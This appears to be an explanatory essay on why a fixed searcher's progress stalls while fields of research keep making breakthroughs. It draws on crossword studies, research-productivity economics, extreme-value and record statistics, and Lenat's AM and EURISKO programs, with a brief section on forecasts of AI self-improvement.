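# Diminishing returns in problem-solving: why one searcher stalls while breakthroughs recur

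## What is the difference between a searcher that stalls and a history that stalls?

Problem-solving has diminishing returns when the first hours, experiments or researchers bring large gains and later ones bring smaller gains. Eventually, more of the same may bring nothing. This happens to both people and computer programs, and economists who measure research productivity find something similar in whole industries. But fields of science and technology have also stood still for decades or centuries and then moved quickly once somebody brought in a new idea, instrument or method. Predicting one pattern from the other is risky, as a crossword can show on a small scale.

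### A stuck crossword solver

Suppose a solver has filled in most of a crossword but cannot get the last six clues. The solver gets one of them in the next half hour and none in the half hour after that. Then a friend who knows opera and baseball fills in three of the remaining five in a minute, though the clues have not become any easier. The letters from those three answers help the first solver get a fourth. A dictionary, or simply a better solver, might have had the same effect as the friend.

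A *searcher* is anything that looks for solutions, such as the solver, a research team, a program or a civilisation. A *fixed searcher* keeps the same ability, methods and tools while it works, roughly as the solver does when alone with a pencil. A *stall* is a period, long for the task, in which effort continues but progress is slight or nil, like the solver's barren half hour. The *pool of discoveries* is the set of answers the solver can reach with the current vocabulary and letters, and the stall begins when few of them remain to be found. The *bottleneck* is whatever limits progress at a given time, here a lack of opera and baseball terms. A *breakthrough* is an advance that makes many previously unreachable results reachable, as the friend's arrival does on a small scale. The friend's arrival also moves the bottleneck, since the one remaining clue may depend on a pun that neither of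 them sees.

Thanasuan and Mueller (2014), in *Crossword expertise as recognitional decision making*, gave 21 undergraduates, most of whom rarely did crosswords, and 14 experts from the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament 25 minutes to solve the same 78-clue puzzle. No undergraduate finished, and on average they completed about 24 answers. Every expert finished, in about five minutes on average, with about 77 answers correct. That result alone does not show that the undergraduates had stalled, because they may still have been making slow progress when time ran out.

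To separate the effects of speed and fluency, Thanasuan and Mueller simulated solvers and varied the two independently. Speed was the time a solver took to retrieve a candidate answer, either a quarter of a second or three seconds. Fluency was the chance of producing the word once its meaning had come to mind. That chance is 1 − e^(−sr), where s is the strength of the link between clue and answer and r is a fluency setting, 15 for fluent solvers and 0.5 for disfluent ones. With a link of strength 0.1, a fluent solver produces the word about 78% of the time and a disfluent one about 5%.

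The fast, disfluent simulated solvers did about twice as well as the average undergraduate, then levelled off with around 75% of the puzzle complete. The slow, fluent ones were behind them at 25 minutes but, with enough time, matched the accuracy of the best. Extra time therefore made up for slowness much more than for poor access to words. All the simulated solvers drew on one database of more than four million clues and answers, so the ones that levelled off were failing to retrieve words that the database held. Thanasuan and Mueller remark that most people recognise most crossword answers as soon as they see them. The model's settings were chosen to resemble the two groups, and it illustrates a mechanism rather than measuring a ceiling for real novices, who seem to be both slower and less fluent than experts.

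A human solver is never perfectly fixed either. The Washington Post described the familiar case in which a solver can't find an answer, gives up and moves on to another clue, and then the answer comes to them clearly. Each new answer in a crossword also supplies letters for the answers that cross it. A fixed searcher can therefore accumulate results and use them, but the equipment it searches with stays the same.

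### What stays constant, and what does not

The philosopher Haack (2001), in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, compared scientific knowledge to part of a vast crossword that generations of specialists gradually fill in, some good at anagrams, others at puns or literary allusions. Einstein had earlier made a similar comparison, saying that a scientist may propose any word but only one solves the whole puzzle. Haack notes that, unlike a crossword, science has no designer and no solution printed in the next day's paper. This difference matters a lot for stalls, because a stuck crossword solver knows that the clue has an answer, while a stuck scientist may be looking for something that does not exist.

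An email exchange from February 1999 includes an early attempt to distinguish a stalled mind from a stalled science. Brown (1999), in *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, argued that a mind improving its own problem-solving would find the work self-limiting, because in any one domain it eventually applies all the known methods, and inventing new ones is slow and erratic. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Intelligence, IE, and SI*, replied that, as far as anyone knows, this holds only for a "constant intelligence" that keeps examining the same problem and may stop making progress. Over a wider stretch of history, Yudkowsky wrote, there are breakthroughs and bottlenecks, and each halt lasts until a new stimulus ends it.

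The distinction is a good one, but Yudkowsky blurs it by applying "constant intelligence" to the historical case too. One mind with one problem and a species with a growing library are constant in quite different respects. Brown supplied part of what was missing a day later, in *RE: Intelligence, IE, and SI* (1999). Brown wrote that the stall means one approach has stopped producing results, and that in a population of equally able minds somebody will eventually restate the problem in different terms, but offered no argument that somebody must.

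So what does recorded history hold constant? Mainly the brain, and that only roughly. The anthropologists Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction…*, re-examined a claim that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They found no such change, and Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size* quotes them as finding no reduction in any period since the species began. Others disagree; *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain Anatomy* puts the loss at about 10% over the last 10,000 years. Volume is a crude measure of ability in any case. For present purposes the dispute matters little, since neither side reports the kind of growth that could account for the steam engine or the vaccine. (The constancy of the brain is also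 the starting point of an argument about machine intelligence in Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.)

Almost everything around the brain has changed:

- **The number of researchers.** The economist Benjamin Jones, whom the essay *Scientific stagnation* quotes at length, estimated that the United States had about 19 times as many knowledge-producing workers at the end of the twentieth century as at its start.
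- **Stored knowledge.** A scientist almost always builds on what others have found, from the work of earlier generations to last month's results. Learning it takes time. On Jones's estimates, the century's leading innovators typically became active in research at 23 at its beginning and at 31 at its end.
- **Instruments.** Haack's example is a 4.3-pound Martian meteorite, which a recovery team found in 1984. The argument over whether it carried traces of ancient life rested on lasers, a mass spectrometer and a high-resolution electron microscope. Without them there would have been nothing to argue about.
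- **Organisation.** Researchers specialise more and work in larger groups. Jones found that the size of the teams behind patents was growing by more than 10% a decade.
- **The choice of problems.** The crossword solver has to finish this grid. A research community can leave a question alone for fifty years and return when some other field has turned up the missing piece.

The last item weakens the comparison between history and a single search more than the others do. Historical progress consists partly of people moving to problems where they could make progress. A record of steady advance across all of science can therefore include any number of problems on which nobody got anywhere.

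The economist Robin Hanson raised a different difficulty in *What is Intelligence?*, a post in a 1996 mailing-list archive. He doubted that there is some central quality of intelligence that has stayed fixed while knowledge grew. Perhaps what makes people smart is mostly what they know and how fast they can think. If so, someone who has learned algebra is a better searcher than an equally gifted person born before algebra, and history has no constant searcher. This seems a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't undermine the comparison. A fixed searcher by definition keeps the same tools, methods and ability, so it doesn't matter which of these algebra counts as.

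A stall shows only that one searcher, with its particular equipment, has nearly emptied the pool it could reach. To conclude that progress is over, we must also assume that no differently equipped searcher would do better. That assumption is often false, as the example of the friend who knows opera and baseball illustrates.

The other argument is that because people kept making progress throughout history, this searcher will too. That progress continued while new people, instruments and questions kept arriving, and a solver working alone does not acquire these by waiting. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the searcher will change in the ways that history did. Either conclusion may be true in a given case, but it does not follow from the evidence people usually offer for it.

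A stalled history is stronger evidence of difficulty than a stalled searcher if many differently equipped people tried to solve the problem and failed. *Scientific stagnation* describes Euclidean geometry and astronomy as making essentially no progress between the first century BC and the Renaissance. How much we can infer from that about the difficulty of geometry depends on how many people were working on it during those centuries.

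### Returns diminish, progress slows, progress ends

People who say science is "running out" may mean any of three things. Returns diminish when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Progress slows when the total gain per year or decade falls. Progress ends when the gains stop. The claims get stronger in that order, and people often treat evidence for a weaker one as evidence for a stronger one.

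Growing effort is what keeps them apart. In this invented field the workforce doubles every decade while each researcher's output falls by 40%:

| Decade | Researchers | Results per researcher | Total results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 400 | 3.6 | 1,440 |

Returns diminish severely, yet every decade produces more than the last. *Scientific stagnation* gives a rougher example of this with real populations. The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and about 6 billion in 2000, 3.75 times as many. If the number of scientists had only kept pace with population, and each scientist in 2000 had been half as productive as one in 1900, total output would still have risen by a factor of almost 1.9, and a casual comparison of the two dates would not have revealed the decline in productivity.

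This lasts only as long as the effort keeps growing. If the workforce stays at 100 and output per person still falls by 40% a decade, the totals for successive decades are 1,000, 600, 360 and 216 results. Progress slows and approaches a ceiling, because the cumulative total can never exceed 2,500 results, however long the work continues.

But slowing does not always imply a ceiling. Suppose the first decade yields 1,000 results and the nth decade yields 1,000/n, so the second yields 500 and the third about 333. The running total passes 2,500 in the seventh decade and eventually exceeds any number, though reaching 10,000 takes more than 120,000 years. After three decades, this series is still behind the one with the ceiling, with 1,833 results against 1,960.

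Much also hangs on what one counts as progress. Economists usually work with growth rates, and a common formula for them, which Jones's namesake Charles Jones introduced in 1995, appears in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above zero, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. If L is constant, technology cannot grow exponentially, but it need not stagnate. With β equal to 1, A drops out of the right-hand side and technology rises by the same amount every year, forever. The percentage growth rate then falls even though the number of discoveries per year stays the same. For example, a stock of 100 that gains 10 a year is growing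 at 10%, but once it reaches 200, the same yearly gain is 5%.

### Why forecasters of AI care

An AI system may or may not resemble the crossword solver. A trained model that attempts one problem repeatedly, without changing at all between attempts, is close to a fixed searcher, so its stalls are weak evidence about what other systems could do.

An AI system may also be one of a great many. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, we will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That resembles the historical growth in the number of searchers, but copies of one model may share the same vocabulary, and the stuck solver got help from a friend with a different one.

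The system may also change as it works. In *self-improvement*, a searcher uses its own results to become a better searcher, and forecasts differ most over how far this can go. Forethought weighs the feedback from better AI researchers against the diminishing returns to improving AI software. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, for the return on each unit of improvement that a system reinvests in itself. If k is below one, each round of improvement produces a smaller one and the process dies out. If k is slightly above one, the process resembles the steady growth of the world economy, and far above one, it becomes explosive. We can't get the value of k from a stalled crossword solver or the history of science, because neither has involved a searcher that could rebuild its own brain.

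## Why does the same searcher gain less from each further attempt?

A fixed searcher's progress slows even if every attempt is as good on average as the first, because each new attempt has to beat the best of all the earlier ones. For example, a sugarcane breeder might grow seedlings with slightly different yields and keep only the best. The thousandth seedling is no worse on average than the first, but it is much less likely to be the best so far.

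In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), the economists Evenson and Kislev model each research attempt as an independent random draw from a distribution, meaning the possible results and the probability of each. Only the best draw so far matters.

### The best of n attempts

Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores x or less. The chance that n independent attempts all score x or less is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. It follows that the nth attempt raises the expected best score by

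gain from attempt n = ∫ F(x)^(n−1) × (1 − F(x)) dx

The expression inside the integral is the chance that all the earlier attempts fell at or below x and the new one lands above it. Since F(x) is less than 1 wherever improvement is still possible, F(x)^(n−1) shrinks as n grows, and so does the gain. This holds for any distribution with a finite expected best. Evenson and Kislev prove a version in which the searcher starts with a technology already in use and tries to improve on it.

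How fast the gains shrink depends on the *tail*, the part of the distribution that holds its rare, extreme values. Suppose the tail is exponential with mean 1, so that the chance of scoring above x is e^(−x) and every extra point makes a result about 2.7 times rarer. The integral then comes to exactly 1/n, and the expected best of n attempts is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

The total gain is about 2.9 after 10 attempts, 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million, so the last 999,000 attempts add only about 6.9.

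Other tails behave very differently. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) reviews the classical theory, which sorts tails into three main classes: those with an upper limit, those without a limit that thin out faster than any power of x, and those that thin out like a power of x. The table gives one example of each. The last is a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which a result twice as good is four times as rare.

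| Distribution | Chance of scoring above x | Expected best of 10 | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | e^(−x) | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 1/x² | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

In the first row, the searcher approaches a ceiling, and the remaining gap after n attempts is 1/(n+1). In the last row, the best result grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so a thousand times as many attempts makes it about 32 times as large. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, derives the general rule that with a Pareto exponent β the best result grows as n^(1/β). Returns still diminish in the last row, where the average gain per attempt falls from about 0.056 over the first thousand attempts to 0.0018 over the first million.

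Diminishing returns alone are therefore weak evidence of how much is left to find, since they appear in all three rows. Knowing which row a real field of research belongs to would help, but that is hard to establish. Economists often assume that ideas have a Pareto tail so that their models produce steady growth, but Jones is uneasy about simply assuming this. Majumdar and colleagues add that samples approach the theoretical patterns so slowly that the patterns are hard to see even in simulations.

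### How long between improvements?

Unlike the size of improvements, their timing doesn't depend on the tail of the distribution. The physicist Krug explains why in *Records in a changing world*. If n attempts are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one sets a record with probability 1/n.

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of records, which is again 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. A searcher that makes a million attempts should expect to set only about 14 records, counting the first attempt. The sum matches the exponential case above because an exponential tail has the same shape above any current best, so a new record beats the old one by 1 on average. Attempt n has a 1/n chance of setting a record, so its expected gain is 1/n.

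The same symmetry shows how long a stall can last. No new record appears between attempts t and m if the best of the first m attempts is among the first t, and the chance of that is t/m. If the last improvement came on attempt 1,000, there is a 50% chance that no other arrives by attempt 2,000 and a 10% chance that none arrives by attempt 10,000. So one time in ten, the searcher goes at least nine times as long as all its previous work without improving, although neither the problem nor the searcher has changed. The average wait for the next record is infinite, and Krug remarks that we can't predict records beforehand.

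These are averages over many possible searches. A searcher that got very lucky early on will wait longer to improve on its best result than one that didn't. Jones's version of the result accounts for this luck. After n attempts, the chance that the next one beats the current best is 1/n multiplied by a random factor that averages 1.

### When an attempt either works or fails

Many problems have no score to improve. A proof is valid or it isn't, and a crossword answer is right or wrong. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the searcher solves the problem within k attempts with probability

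1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this is about 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that the next attempt solves a problem that is still open. On a single problem like this one, it stays at 1% however many attempts have failed, so the searcher isn't really slowing down. Similarly, failing to roll a six twenty times doesn't make a six any less likely on the next roll. For a fixed searcher's hazard rate to fall, the problems must differ in difficulty.

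Suppose the chance p that an attempt solves a problem varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a large set of problems, and the searcher makes k attempts at each. The chance that a problem remains unsolved is (1 − p)^k, which averages 1/(k+1) across the set, so a tenth of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. The next attempt reduces the unsolved share from 1/(k+1) to 1/(k+2), so it solves a fraction 1/(k+2) of the problems still open. The first attempt solves half of the problems, the ninth solves a tenth of what remains, and the ninety-ninth solves a hundredth.

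The searcher solves the easy problems early, so those that remain are mostly ones it never had much chance of solving, even though none of the problems got harder. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates this effect with two invented groups of released prisoners. One group, 80% of the total, relapses into crime at a constant rate of 6% per unit of time, and the other at a constant 1%. The combined rate starts at 5% and falls towards 1%, as if people were gradually reforming, although each person's risk stays the same.

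Vaupel and Yashin apply the idea to oil exploration, where each new barrel had taken more and more drilling to find. Explorers tend to find the largest and most accessible fields first, so discovery could slow down even if geologists were steadily getting better at their jobs.

*Time to Pregnancy* (Sozou and Hartshorne, 2012) applied the same formula to fertility, with each menstrual cycle as an attempt and a different p for each couple, and got good fits to observed waiting times in several populations. The paper also shows that repeated failure is an imperfect sign of a low p. By the formula, a couple with a 13.6% chance of conceiving per cycle still has about a 17% chance of not conceiving within 12 cycles, while a couple with a 1.84% chance per cycle has a 20% chance of conceiving in that time. Couples who haven't conceived after 12 cycles therefore have a lower p on average, but some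 have a relatively high p and have been unlucky.

The same arithmetic can also describe one problem of unknown difficulty. If every value of p seemed equally likely at first, then after k failures the reasonable estimate of the next attempt's chance of success is 1/(k+2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses as a simple example of learning from experience. The problem's p stays constant, but our estimate of it falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

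### More hard problems, slower progress

An even spread of p is rather optimistic because it puts only one problem in a thousand below p = 0.001. After k attempts, the searcher has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k, which falls slowly as k grows if many problems have p near zero.

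Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) made this exact in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), for some b above zero, then for large k the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). This is a *power law*, which means that multiplying the attempts by a given factor always shrinks the unsolved share by the same proportion. The even spread has b equal to 1, so ten times the attempts leaves a tenth as many problems unsolved. If b is 0.3, ten times the attempts still leaves about half as many, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5.

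If the share of problems with p below x is x^0.3, for example, then about 13% of the problems have a p below 0.001.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, p spread evenly | Unsolved, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.4% |

The searcher in the last column needs more than 2,000 times as many attempts to cut the unsolved share by a factor of ten. Yet on any single problem, its chance of continued failure still shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in data on language models attempting mathematics problems. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share can follow a power law only if the distribution has this kind of pile-up near zero.

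### Slowing down and stopping

In all of these examples, progress slows but never stops. The searcher eventually solves every problem or, where scores have an upper limit, keeps getting closer to it.

If p = 0, further attempts don't help, because the chance that the problem remains unsolved, (1 − 0)^k, is 1 for every k. Either no solution exists, as with the search for a largest prime number, or one exists but this searcher can't produce it. In the second case, whether p = 0 depends on the searcher and its tools as well as the problem. For example, nobody can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but two marks on the ruler make it possible.

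Suppose 10% of problems have p = 0 and the other 90% are spread evenly as before. The unsolved share after k attempts is then 0.1 + 0.9/(k+1), which levels off at 10%. After 9 failures on a problem, the probability that it is impossible rises from 10% to 53%. After 99 failures, that probability is 92%, and the chance that the next attempt works is about 0.08%, compared with 1% if there were no impossible problems.

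That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that hard but possible problems are rare. A problem with p equal to one in a million will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts 99.9% of the time, so a thousand failures hardly distinguish it from a problem with p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues run into the same limit in their data, where they cannot measure any p much smaller than one divided by the number of samples. In general, k failures are good evidence that p is not much bigger than 1/k, but little evidence about whether it is zero.

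Searchers also stop because of cost. In Evenson and Kislev's model, with an exponential tail of mean 1 and a current best of 7, one more trial brings an average gain of e^(−7), or about 0.0009. When that gain is worth less than a trial costs, a sensible searcher gives up, and the technology stops improving. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted, but they treat exhaustion as an economic condition, so the search can start again in the same distribution if trials become cheaper.

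### Why a thousand tries may be worth eight

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but one searcher's attempts usually aren't, because they come from the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. Someone who has misread a crossword clue, for example, may spend half an hour trying answers that all fit the misreading.

van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured this kind of dependence on a large scale. In three successive years, the Dutch casino chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container. Many people guessed more than once, and there were about 1.2 million guesses in all. Averaging several guesses by the same person improved accuracy, but not by much. Even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as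 the average of guesses from two different people.

They explain this by splitting each person's error into a bias shared by the whole crowd, a personal bias that stays the same from guess to guess, and random noise. Averaging one person's repeated guesses reduces only the noise. After van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of learning, the personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise, so repetition could not remove most of the difference between one person's guesses and another's.

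The same split applies to searching for a solution, although a searcher keeps the best attempt and ignores the average, unlike someone guessing a number. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and any two attempts by one searcher have a correlation of 0.8, roughly what van Dolder and van den Assem found for guesses that a person entered at the same time. The part that varies between attempts then has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The best of 1,000 independent normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the searcher's best of 1,000 will average about 0.45 × 3.24 ≈ 1.45. Eight independent attempts do about as well, and a million attempts by the same searcher do about as well as forty independent ones.

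A break between attempts seems to help. In the casino data, the correlation fell to about 0.5 when a person's two guesses were several weeks apart. At that level, 1,000 attempts would be worth more than fifty independent ones. But people chose when to guess again, so the delay may not fully explain the drop.

Attempts can also be correlated because each is a small variation on the last. Majumdar and colleagues show that if the correlation fades after about ξ attempts, n attempts behave roughly like n/ξ independent ones. A searcher whose ideas take 100 attempts to become unrelated to earlier ones therefore gets about ten independent tries out of a thousand. This limits the searcher less than a permanent bias does, because the number of effective attempts keeps growing in proportion to the work.

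The survivor effect is a form of correlation between attempts. Suppose p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The first attempt at an unfamiliar problem then has a 1/2 chance of success, but a second attempt after a failure has only a 1/3 chance. Both attempts share the same unknown p, so a failure on the first makes failure on the second more likely.

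Using many different searchers reduces the correlation between attempts but doesn't guarantee a better result. MIRI cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. One game is not much evidence, but MIRI argues that the crowd used its brains poorly because human speech is such a narrow channel. The crowd may also have struggled to recognise the best of a thousand suggestions, which in chess can be nearly as hard as thinking of the move. That difficulty matters for any calculation that assumes the best of n attempts will be chosen.

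### What changes when the searcher changes

More effort gives the searcher more draws from the same distribution, whereas a new method, instrument or idea changes the distribution. Evenson and Kislev took this distinction from the history of sugarcane breeding in Barbados. From 1880 the island's research station selected the best seedlings from random crosses. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 its breeders began a second programme, choosing parent plants for particular traits, and produced 14 commercially important varieties in ten years.

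The old programme was still running, so the two can be compared within one station and one decade. The old programme needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. The new one needed about 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so its returns were already diminishing too. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because seedlings from the old programme had to compete with the new varieties once those existed. But the old programme's successes had dried up well before 1929.

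Whether changing the distribution of scores helps more than making more attempts depends on the distribution's upper tail. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is 0.999, and a thousandfold increase in attempts raises it to only 0.999999. If a better instrument stretches the range by 10%, so that scores run from 0 to 1.1, the expected best of 1,000 attempts rises to about 1.099. With the better instrument, the expected best of just ten attempts is 1.0, the old maximum.

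With the Pareto tail, the result reverses. A new method that makes every attempt 10% better raises the best of 1,000 attempts from about 56 to 62. Making a million attempts with the old method raises it to 1,772, so the searcher should keep going with that method if it has the resources for that many attempts.

The exponential tail lies in between, and the outcome depends on how the new method raises scores. Suppose it doubles the average score from 1 to 2. If it adds 1 to every score, the expected best of 1,000 attempts rises only from 7.5 to 8.5, far below the 14.4 expected from a million attempts with the old method. If it doubles every score, the expected best of 1,000 rises to 15.0, slightly above 14.4.

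When a problem is either solved or unsolved, raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, has the greatest advantage over making more attempts when p is zero. No number of attempts can succeed at that point, but raising p to 1% gives a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. If p is already one in 10,000, doubling it only raises the chance of success within 100 attempts from 1% to 2%, while making 100,000 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem.

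After a single change of distribution, gains come quickly again and then diminish. Krug explains that records keep arriving at a steady rate if either the number of attempts grows exponentially or the distribution keeps improving by a constant amount. In practice, the number of attempts may grow too slowly. Krug describes an earlier study of Olympic records, which estimated that the population of potential athletes grew by about 8% between one Games and the next. At that rate, there would be a record in a given event at about 7% of Games. Real records were considerably more frequent, which led other researchers to model athletes who also improve.

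Evenson and Kislev reach a similar conclusion about research. Suppose basic science raises every possible result by 0.1 a year, and applied researchers test a fixed number of samples each year from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With one trial a year, the technology in use settles at about 2.3 above the bottom of the distribution, where the expected yearly gain is also 0.1. With 1,000 trials a year, it settles at about 9.2. After that, both technologies improve by 0.1 a year, so the thousandfold increase in effort produces a one-time gain of 6.9 but doesn't change the long-run rate of progress.

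## What happens when an AI system is left to work on one problem?

A program is a better fixed searcher than a person because its author can hold its methods constant and record everything it tries. An early example is AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis to explore elementary mathematics and look for worthwhile concepts. AM got from sets to prime numbers in about an hour of processor time, then began to produce mostly junk. Lenat spent years working out why, and built a successor, EURISKO, that could change its own rules.

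### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

According to Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and union, and little information about each beyond its definition. It also had 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for what to try in a given situation. Some proposed new concepts, some filled in facts about old ones, and some rated how interesting a concept was. AM had no particular theorem to aim for and could hardly prove anything.

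Each concept came with about 20 blanks for things like examples, generalisations and conjectures, so AM began with about 2,000 small tasks. It kept them on a list with the reasons for doing each, picked the task with the best reasons, and ran whichever heuristics applied. The heuristics filled in blanks, defined new concepts and added tasks to the list.

One of AM's tasks was to find examples of equal sets. A heuristic compared random pairs of sets and found that hardly any were equal, so a second heuristic added a task to look for looser kinds of equality. The original definition of equality compared the first elements of two lists and then the rest. When AM reached the new task, a third heuristic removed parts of this definition. One cut left a test of whether two lists had the same first element, and another left a test of whether they had the same length.

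Lists of the same length contain the same number of things, so AM was now close to arithmetic. A heuristic called CANONIZE searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become identical. It did this by replacing every element with the symbol T, so a list of five Ts could stand for the number five. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines this step closely. Addition, multiplication and divisors followed. Another heuristic led AM to study inputs that give extreme results. For divisors, these were numbers with very few of them, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes.

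AM later produced the conjecture that every number has only one factorisation into primes, as well as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known both for centuries, but *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, lists two ideas that were new to Lenat. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor, and Lenat developed a small theory of them before learning that the Indian mathematician Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. The other was a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture. Any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees, if 0 and 1 count as primes.

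AM defined about 200 new concepts in all. The thesis chapter counts about 130 of them as reasonable things to explore and about two dozen as significant, while the 1982 article puts the reasonable ones at about half. The difference shows how loose these judgements are, and the program's author made both. The failures were bad ones, such as an operation that checks whether two objects are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third. AM also composed composition with itself until it had an operation that needs five others as inputs and is almost useless.

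### Why AM halted

According to *Evaluating AM*, AM stopped more because it lacked rules for making new rules than because it was short of computer time or memory. Most search programs use heuristics to prune a space of legal moves, and without them would wander about in that space. AM needed its heuristics to suggest the moves, and would have done nothing without them. It could therefore discover only what its 243 heuristics could lead it to.

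Those rules suited set theory, and AM had left set theory behind. Lenat illustrates the problem with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. AM had defined them in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, divisors in terms of multiplication, multiplication in terms of addition, and addition in terms of set union. Only at the bottom of that chain were there any heuristics specific enough to help. AM was studying number theory with advice about sets, and its share of useless definitions shot up. It defined the numbers that are both odd and even. It also looked for "prime triples" and conjectured, correctly, that 3, 5, 7 is the only one, but had no way to see why. (One of any three numbers spaced like that is divisible by 3.)

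The best evidence that heuristics were the bottleneck comes from a small experiment. Lenat gave AM a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, and the same decline soon set in. Adding heuristics specific to geometry delayed the decline, which fits this explanation, but did not prevent it. Redirecting AM's effort helped less. A user could interrupt and tell AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, but *Evaluating AM* reports that it then stayed within finite set theory and never reached infinite sets.

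Haase, who rebuilt Lenat's programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a more general explanation. Suppose a program has a fixed stock of concepts and a fixed set of ways to combine them. If it combines two at a time, 115 concepts give 115 × 115 = 13,225 ordered pairs for each way, and a computer can try them all. To get further, the program has to use its new concepts in the next round of combinations, and the number of possible concepts then grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

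CANONIZE failed this requirement. It could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as adding, deleting or reordering elements. Its output was a list of identical Ts, which had no structure left for it to work on. AM used the heuristic once, to arrive at numbers, and by Haase's analysis could never have used it again. So more computer time could not have produced another step like this one, which was AM's most important.

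### EURISKO, a program that could change its rules

An obvious remedy was to let the program look for heuristics too. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes the cycle AM had followed: gather examples, notice patterns, turn the patterns into conjectures, and define new concepts that make the conjectures shorter to state. Lenat added two steps for EURISKO, which would occasionally turn its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, change how it represented its knowledge.

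Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that when AM's methods were applied to heuristics, the resulting rules were nearly always useless or worse. The trouble was that AM's earlier success had owed a lot to the programming language LISP. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program, and because LISP has close ties to mathematics, a small change to the program often gave another meaningful concept. For instance, AM could take the definition of a set whose elements are all sets, replace "Set" with "List" throughout, and get a definition that still made sense. Lenat came to think that AM had really been exploring the space of short LISP programs, which made its success look more like a fluke.

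AM may also have halted because its definitions grew too long. It built new definitions out of old ones, so they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything sensible. Heuristics were longer still, and many had a condition or an action that ran to more than a page. Lenat solved this by breaking each heuristic into many short, labelled pieces. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the old operations again produced a high share of good rules. EURISKO could define new kinds of piece, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

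EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in the national tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 adjustable features, so nobody could check all the designs. Lenat started EURISKO with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and proposed general rules that might explain which side won. It tested these rules against earlier battles and, when several survived, designed new fleets to decide between them. At first it made alterations at random, but it gradually came to use the rules to choose them.

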